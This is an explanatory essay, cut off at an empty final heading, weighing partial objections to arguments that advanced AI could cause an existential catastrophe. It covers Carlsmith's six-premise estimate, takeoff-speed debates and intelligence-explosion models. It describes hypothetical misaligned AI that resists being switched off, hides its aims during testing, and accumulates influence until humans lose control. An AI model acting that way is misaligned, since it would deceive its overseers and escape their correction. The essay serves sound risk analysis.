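# Partial objections to AI catastrophe: how they lower the probability and why a few percent can still matter

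## The standard argument and what a partial objection does to it

The standard argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction goes as follows. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at the kinds of work that confer power, such as science, engineering and strategy. Some of these systems will have goals their makers did not intend. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the systems will try to get it, and people may fail to stop them.

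Some critics think the argument fails outright, for instance because no machine could ever match human intelligence. Others accept its general form but doubt particular steps. They may expect progress to be gradual enough for developers to catch their mistakes, or expect systems that learn from human writing to end up with roughly human goals. These doubts are partial objections, which make a premise less likely without refuting it. A person can accept several of them and still put the probability of catastrophe at a few percent. Some writers call them weak counter-arguments, where "weak" refers to their effect on the conclusion, not their quality.

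*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) is a good example of a partial objection. It reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present techniques. Kraus found the prediction unproven because he thought it was still unclear how hard it is to control an AI system's goals, whether a system with bad goals would win a conflict with humanity, and what would happen in the years before such a system existed. He also wrote that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

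### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes misalignment from ordinary failure. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudges a share price, it is not misaligned, because it pursued the right objective, though badly. Misaligned behaviour involves competently pursuing the wrong objective. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and ordinary failure to an employee giving a bad presentation.

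Many forms of misalignment would not endanger humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and has a flawed objective, so that in certain storms it supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. The other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain influence or stop engineers from repairing it.

The argument that flaws like this could lead to catastrophe depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, drawing on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, listed such means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A grid controller can't supply power to a town after engineers switch it off, so a capable enough controller would have some reason to stop them. Carlsmith points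 to a rudimentary case in an experiment by the AI company OpenAI, in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, yet both teams learned to take control of movable objects, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith treats the thesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, even where such plans would work.

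An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems take control from humanity as a whole, whether or not people die. Most writers assume that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith estimates the probability of this separately.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People often conflate several claims about it. A takeoff might be fast in calendar time. It might be discontinuous, meaning that capability jumps much further than the earlier trend would predict. It might leave one company or one system far ahead of everyone else. And it might involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors and progress accelerates as a result. Carlsmith notes that these need not occur together. For example, a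 takeoff could be very fast and still follow the earlier trend, with several developers keeping pace with one another throughout.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and later writers on both sides have worked from it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto his premises. Thorstad, who does not think the argument succeeds, treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and gives each premise the short label used in the table below.

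The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

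| Premise | What it claims, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
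| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his estimate for Possibility on forecasts by colleagues and outside experts, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He gave Incentives 80% because planning and an understanding of the world would be useful for the work people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20% is the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems could do that work just as well.

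The Alignment Difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet with how hard it is to build one that behaves badly but looks good enough to release. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a useful APS system that never sought power in unintended ways under any physically possible circumstances, but he was much less sure about the comparison in the premise. Training that penalises every visible attempt to gain power might prevent much of this behaviour, and testing should expose many faults before release. But a capable system might hide its aims during testing, and a company might release a doubtful system because the profits were large.

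The trillion-dollar threshold in Power-Seeking is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith left a 35% chance that this premise would fail because he expected "warning shots", meaning earlier and smaller incidents in weaker systems that people could respond to, and because companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid losses of that size. He gave Disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage still falls far short of ending human control. He admitted that he had thought little about Catastrophe.

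The six figures multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. When he left for the AI company Anthropic in 2025, he described himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median view there.

He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, with good reason. Using low and high values for each premise, he got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also worried that the number of premises might distort the answer, since a person reluctant to call anything nearly certain will get a lower overall probability simply by adding steps. To check this, he compressed the argument into three premises, gave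 them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again reached about 5%. He conceded that this was weak confirmation, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### How a weaker premise changes the total

The calculation uses a general rule for the probability that several claims are all true:

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

Here p1 is the probability of the first claim, and p2 is the probability of the second if the first is true. Each later figure is also a conditional probability, which assumes that all the earlier claims are true. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, for example, assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so it is much higher than the overall chance he gave of humanity losing control to AI.

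Because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, wherever it comes in the chain. If a critic persuades someone to lower Alignment Difficulty from 40% to 20%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Halving Possibility or Disempowerment instead would have the same effect. Halving two premises brings the total to 1.3%, and halving all six brings it to 0.08%, one sixty-fourth of the original.

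On these figures, a single objection would have to be very strong to make the risk negligible. To bring Carlsmith's total below one in a thousand by disputing Alignment Difficulty alone, a critic would have to give that premise a probability below 0.8%. The critic would have to be nearly certain that well-behaved systems will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people still want to release. Few arguments about a technology that does not yet exist can justify that much confidence.

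The same arithmetic can also raise the estimate. Someone who treats Possibility and Incentives as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets 9.9%, nearly double his total of about 5%. So a critic who makes a good case against one premise may still end up above 5% if the evidence for another has grown stronger.

The calculations above change one premise and hold the rest fixed, but real evidence often bears on several at once. The product also covers only catastrophes that pass through all six steps, so Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases where AI systems seek power by some other path.

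### Partial and decisive objections

A decisive objection would, if sound, bring the probability of catastrophe close to zero. The online post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects such objections, each meant to refute the whole case by itself. One is that true intelligence can arise only in biological systems, perhaps because brains depend on quantum effects that computers cannot reproduce. If that is right, Possibility is zero and so is the product, no matter how hard alignment would be or whether governments would react in time.

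One partial objection comes from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), which lists holes she saw in the standard argument. Grace divides the argument into three claims: that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, that their goals are likely to be bad (roughly as bad by human standards as an empty universe), and that systems with bad goals would have the power to prevail over humans, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating resources. This division is coarser than Carlsmith's. Goal-directedness corresponds roughly to the planning in his definition of an APS system and to his Incentives premise, bad goals to Alignment Difficulty, and the power to prevail to Disempowerment.

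One of Grace's objections to the second part is that small differences in values may not be catastrophic. People differ in what they value, even after long reflection, so "human values" must cover a range. If an AI system's goals fell within that range, a future under its influence would not necessarily be worse, in expectation, than one shaped by other people. To establish doom, one therefore has to show that the system's values will differ from human values by enough to be catastrophic, not only that developers cannot align it perfectly. Grace points out that nobody knows how large a difference that would take.

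If Grace is right, the case for catastrophe is weaker, because some imperfectly aligned systems would be tolerable. But her objection doesn't show that training will produce one of them. Grace herself describes one way it could fail badly, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals while holding quite different ones. So a reader who accepts the objection in full should lower the probability of bad goals, by an amount that depends on how likely such a system seems, but not to zero. Grace calls the holes she identifies in the argument "gaps", and says that she might even think a given gap can probably be filled.

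Decisive and partial objections differ less in practice than in definition, because people are rarely certain that a decisive objection is sound. Someone who gives even odds to the claim that machines cannot be intelligent can put Possibility no higher than 50%. If they would otherwise have been sure of Possibility, this halves their estimate of the total risk, as a good partial objection might. Their estimate falls close to zero only if they are nearly certain of a decisive objection. The *Taxonomy* post notes that weaker versions of its positions can combine, as when someone thinks both that superintelligence is somewhat far off and that the danger could be solved fairly quickly. It adds that many sceptics nonetheless hold their view because of a clear position on a single question.

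### Which version of the argument an objection meets

How much an objection weakens the argument also depends on which version it targets. In the older version, which owes most to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the danger comes chiefly from one system that suddenly pulls far ahead of every rival, by improving itself or in some other way, and gains control of the world before anyone can respond. Kraus suspects that the recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares depends on something similar. They distinguish sharply between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return, and he thinks they may be assuming that machine intelligence will rise sharply past some threshold.

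Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume such a leap. He grants that a rapid takeoff would make matters worse, since people would have less time to learn from early failures, but he thinks serious risk can arise without one. His argument also doesn't require a single dominant system. He observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the world. If the most capable AI systems were generally seeking power in unintended ways and also driving most scientific and economic growth, he would consider the human position "tenuous" however gradually it had come about.

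A convincing case for gradual progress would therefore remove most of the support for the older argument. It would be a partial objection to Carlsmith's argument, mainly weakening the Power-Seeking and Disempowerment premises, where having time to notice and correct mistakes matters most.

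## Whether AI capabilities arrive in a sudden jump

The older version of the argument depends on one system pulling far ahead of every rival before anyone can respond. In most tellings, researchers first build an AI system with roughly human abilities. Its owners might then run it on much more computing power, or it might rewrite its own code and get better at doing so each time.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, says that two features of the classic story of AI catastrophe arguably require a large, sudden jump in AI progress: a single party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single moment of deployment on which everything depends. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.)

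Clara Collier, like Kraus, suspects that the recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares relies on such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test of aligning a superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier replies that this is true only if today's systems are so different from the dangerous ones that studying them teaches nothing, and that the book barely defends the sharp rise in ability that would create such a difference. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of her essay by saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier still thinks he can't be certain of doom without some radical discontinuity. Her objection is partial because she does worry about superintelligent AI.

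### Garfinkel's two jumps

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to the subject through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and later doubted parts of its argument. His *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separates two jumps that people often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" is a leap from AI systems of little consequence to an extremely capable one. An "explosive aftermath" is very rapid improvement from that first capable system to superintelligence. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* calls these a discontinuity "to" AGI and a discontinuity "from" it, and notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

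In a 2020 interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel mainly disputes the assumption that advanced AI will emerge suddenly. He said many presentations of the risk assume a "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI produces only narrow tools that hardly change the world for years. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that matches a person at most mental tasks. As far as he could remember, *Superintelligence* never argued that this was more likely than gradual progress, and concentrated on what would happen afterward.

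On the gradual path Garfinkel described, AI systems learn to do more tasks each year, and individual systems slowly become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most things much better, and many other highly capable systems exist alongside it. Another possibility, which he credited to his colleague Eric Drexler, is that specialised systems keep outperforming general ones and do most of the important work. Garfinkel thought a messier mixture was perhaps most likely.

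If AI emerges gradually, explosive progress afterward is also less likely to leave one system in charge. Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, suggested that the jump might come later, once a single system could contribute more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that the system would have needed an earlier jump to get that far ahead.

He thought gradual progress would let people extrapolate from trends, see small failures before large ones, and use the AI systems of each stage to help check the next. He didn't think this would settle the matter, and gave climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly.

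Garfinkel put the probability of a large jump of the classic kind below 10%, which he called a somewhat made-up number. He also gave at least a one in three chance that technological and economic change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he gave less than a 5% chance that the transition would take two years or less. He says in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode* that he recorded the interview about a year before its release, so these estimates predate most of the systems people now argue about.

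He thought human evolution was the evidence most likely to change his mind. Chimpanzees make rudimentary tools, while humans have gone to the moon, and relatively few generations and genetic changes separate the two. If AI development followed the same course, very little might happen for decades and then a great deal in a year. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for surviving and getting on with others, and it isn't clear that early humans were far ahead of their relatives at that. Engineers who aimed directly at science or planning might well have got a chimpanzee-sized version of those abilities first. Humans may also owe their success less to a leap in individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group share what each member discovers.

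### Lumpiness and continuous takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it arrives in large chunks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he explained that the answer affects how soon people need to prepare. Suppose human-level AI is expected, on average, in two hundred years. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, there is about a 0.5% chance of it next year, and people who worry about it have to prepare now. If it depends on many small advances, it will take roughly two hundred years, give or take perhaps 10%, and they can wait.

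Hanson thought that most innovation is of the second kind. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from the early nineteenth century, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Similarly, in every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, was a jump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which smooths out their effect.

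The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, which measure how much researchers use a paper and only loosely how much it improves a machine. Hanson claimed that Yudkowsky and others overestimated the probability of a sudden jump, not that one was impossible. In the same interview he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since 2019 makes that forecast hard to defend, but the claim about lumpiness can still be true, because small advances can come in quick succession.

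Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar case in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", though he expected much faster change. He argued that AI will be "merely very powerful" before it is incredibly powerful. For example, AI will be able to make the world economy grow by 50% in a year before it can make it grow by 100%, and he thought the gap would probably be years.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why technologies usually improve gradually. If engineers can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well after nine-tenths of a year, because most technologies combine many small inventions and work to some extent without a few of them. One of the two main exceptions is a field that hardly anyone is working on, such as powered flight before the Wright brothers, where a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row. The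 other is a technology with a physical threshold, such as nuclear weapons, where a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. AI can't be a neglected field if it is as profitable as everyone in this debate expects, so someone who predicts a jump has to show that intelligence has a threshold.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI capabilities would arrive in a sudden jump. He thought an AI that improves itself will either soon run out of improvements or accelerate out of control, because anything in between would require an unlikely balance. Christiano answers that AI will speed up AI research a little before it speeds it up a lot. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out an uncomfortable consequence of Christiano's view: other things being equal, human-level AI arrives sooner if AI starts to accelerate research before reaching that level than if all the acceleration comes at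 the end.

Some people still argue for a sudden jump. *Foom and doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small group discovers a different and much more powerful kind of AI. The obvious objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would already have found it if it existed. The post concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies, but it gives a few examples, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that large industries can overlook good ideas, though a better bat is a much smaller discovery than a new kind of intelligence.

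### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts collected historical records to find out how often technologies jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention now takes it to 800. It has gained 200 units in five years, which would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity moderate if it was between ten and a hundred years and large if it was more. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

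They examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and twelve of the 38 (32%) had one that was large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of the large, robust discontinuities. The table gives some of the results.

| Development | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
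| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | About 400 years, or 11 to 13 on another reading of the trend |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |
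| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Playing strength | No jump over 10 years |

The two AI cases favour Garfinkel, though AlexNet had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of trend depends on which trend is chosen. The ship was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing in size faster than exponentially, and if that growth continued, the gap almost disappears. Someone looking at ten thousand years of world economic output can likewise see the industrial revolution as a break or as the steep part of a single accelerating curve.

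AI Impacts treats the 32% figure as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, plausibly had a big discontinuity. It also says that a stricter investigation might confirm only a third of these as large and robust, which would lower the figure to 8%. A comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can make real discontinuities disappear by choosing a convenient measure and time window.

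Even if the 24% is right, it is the probability that a technology has a big jump at some point in its history, whereas the classic argument depends on a jump around the arrival of AGI. AI Impacts found that trends averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of data, and that 1.4% of new data points produced one. These rates favour the sceptics, but they apply to AI only if AI is an ordinary technology, which the two sides dispute. AI Impacts was not convinced by any of the arguments for treating AGI as an exception, but still called the question open.

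### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and the company's newer GPT-6 Astra at 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The largest single step was about 6 points, or about five months of progress at that rate.

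This is nowhere near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Even a moderate one would require ten years of progress in a single step, which here means at least 140 points, more than three times the entire rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. But when a trend is this steep, a jump can be very large and still fall short of the standard. Three years' progress in one release wouldn't count, though it might be too much for any government to handle.

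Epoch also found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity too, so this acceleration is a better candidate than any single model. It could also have been a gradual acceleration that looks sudden when fitted with two straight lines. Either way, AI systems did not leap from unimportant to dangerous.

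An index that averages many tests can hide a sudden change in one ability. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the software setup that the foundation considers fair for comparing companies, and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

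So the best comparable score went from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months, while the Epoch index showed no unusual step. One explanation is that tests can make steady progress look sudden. If the tasks are of similar difficulty, a steadily improving system will fail nearly all of them for years and then pass most of them within a few months. The July result also suggests a steep climb rather than a single leap. AI Impacts said it would take the possibility of a discontinuity near AGI more seriously if recent AI progress had already produced one on a measure people had been working to improve. In March, ARC-AGI-3 was too new to have much of an earlier trend for comparison.

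But real abilities can have thresholds as well. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the jump in transatlantic speed this way. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. An AI system might likewise improve steadily at every part of a cyberattack and still go quite suddenly from completing none to completing most. A smooth index wouldn't rule this out. Such jumps can be predictable, though. Grace thinks people who followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles in 1957.

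On the whole, the record supports Garfinkel's doubts about sudden emergence. AI has become more general through a series of systems that hundreds of millions of people use, whereas people who expected a sudden jump thought there would be only narrow systems of little consequence before human-level AI. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years between the two.

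Garfinkel also thought that if human labour became irrelevant within about ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. This view has held up less well, because the index shows that a steep enough trend could make labour irrelevant that quickly without a jump.

### Catastrophe without a jump

To see how far the objection lowers the risk, it helps to split the probability of catastrophe in two:

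P(catastrophe) = P(jump) × P(catastrophe if jump) + P(no jump) × P(catastrophe if no jump)

As an invented example, someone might think a jump is as likely as not, and put the risk of catastrophe at 50% with a jump and 4% without one. Their total risk is 27%. If Garfinkel persuades them that a jump has only a 10% chance, the total falls to 8.6%. If he persuades them that there will certainly be no jump, it is still 4%. The objection removes most of the risk here, but it can't take the total below the risk from gradual progress. Lowering that risk requires separate arguments.

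Gradual progress may still be too fast for people to manage. Without any sudden jump, a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three. Legislatures can take longer than that to pass and enforce a law. Garfinkel's picture is reassuring largely because people would have time to learn from mistakes, but gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee that time.

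Gradual progress also spreads control more widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* grants that a slow takeoff would let people test AI systems slightly below human level and win government support. But the outcome would depend on ordinary competition between companies and states. There would be many chances to influence events, but nobody would be in overall control.

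Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes how such a world might go wrong. In the first half, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Profits and reported crimes, for example, are much easier to measure than whether customers are better off or streets are safer. As AI gets better at improving these measures, they become worse guides to what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. In the second half, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake because training happened to reward behaviour that gained them influence. They behave well while that serves them, until a shock such as a war or natural disaster sets off failures in many systems at once and people can't recover control. The end may be abrupt even though no system has leapt ahead of the others.

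This is so different from the older story that the philosopher Will MacAskill asked whether people worried about AI had changed their argument but kept their conclusion. That would be a bad sign, because the conclusion may never have depended on the original argument. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the two camps agree more than they appear to. Both expect very fast progress once AI reaches human level, but they disagree about what happens before then. This answers part of MacAskill's worry. However, losing control through bad measurements is a separate danger from losing it to a single superintelligence, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

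Hanson read the newer story, Christiano's, as a case of the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. A shareholder has this problem with a chief executive, and a patient has it with a surgeon. As Hanson understood Christiano, the intelligence of AI agents would make this ordinary problem catastrophic. Hanson objected that economists who study the problem have not found that it gets worse when agents are smarter.

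According to Hanson in the AI Impacts interview, Christiano replied that he was worried about a redistribution of wealth and had not been describing an agency problem. This baffled Hanson, who had taken agency failure to be the whole point of the essay. He added that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and that he didn't see why AI would do so on a larger scale or more suddenly than earlier changes.

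When a chief executive overpays himself, the money still belongs to a person, and the shareholders can dismiss him or sue him. If AI systems with unintended goals gained wealth and influence in the same way, people would no longer hold either, and dismissal and lawsuits would work only while people still controlled the institutions that enforce them. Hanson's evidence is also about human agents, who are never vastly more capable than the people they work for. It is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes an agent disloyal, but it is much less informative about how much a disloyal agent could take if it were far more capable than everyone trying to supervise it.

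## Whether models of runaway AI progress hold up

Even without a sudden jump, progress could become much faster once AI systems do AI research themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

That doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress could then slow down even if machines did all the research. Economists and AI researchers have since turned Good's argument into equations that show when it works. Critics object that the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured well. This objection is partial, because dangerous AI could also arrive without runaway progress.

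### The feedback equation

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power (or "compute"). Let R be the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only about 50%. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30%, unless research effort rises to compensate.

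While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI systems do all of it, on a fixed number of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing all the research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take about 7% longer than the one before.

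When λ exceeds β, the equation has A reaching infinity on a particular date. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats the date as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For A to reach infinity in finite time, the length of each round of improvement has to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if each round needs a new training run, the rounds would stop getting shorter early on.

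### Competing estimates

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if it is above 1. During a period of steady growth, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli gathers several estimates and adds his own. The table shows some of these figures.

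| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Compute needed to run AI models, combined with training data (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above it. Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and their co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider returns of 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that the returns stay at that level and that nothing else gets in the way, and they stress how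 limited the data are.

Tadepalli thinks a single ratio is not enough, because in the basic equation enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a brilliant one. He separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems get from each unit of compute on tasks they can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else, and if only capability improves, companies have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

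He then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. The simulations are more useful for showing what people need to find out, such as the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten.

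### When compute runs short

The argument so far assumes that research effort (R) grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 experiments a month. If it replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones, it can still run only 1,000 experiments a month. It will choose and design them better, but at some point extra thinking may stop helping. If so, R stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, and progress slows.

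Whether this happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If it is below 1, the supply of compute caps research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find over time. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

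Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. They got 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which makes each experiment more expensive, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

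The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of nearly full-sized experiments. The data are also weak because the authors had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and that experiments took the rest.

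Knowing how much researchers can learn from small experiments would settle the matter. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could get better at it, though small experiments may reveal little about methods that only work at large scale. To escape the ceiling, however, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, not just improve once. If AI systems learned to get the same information from experiments a thousandth of the size, the company in the example could run a million of them, but it would eventually need more.

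Training compute could also be a limit. Past software improvements have helped large models more than small ones, so software progress might slow if companies stopped building larger models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take this possibility seriously but say companies may have found methods that suit large models because they planned to build large models. With a fixed supply of compute, companies would have looked for different methods.

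### Thorstad's objections

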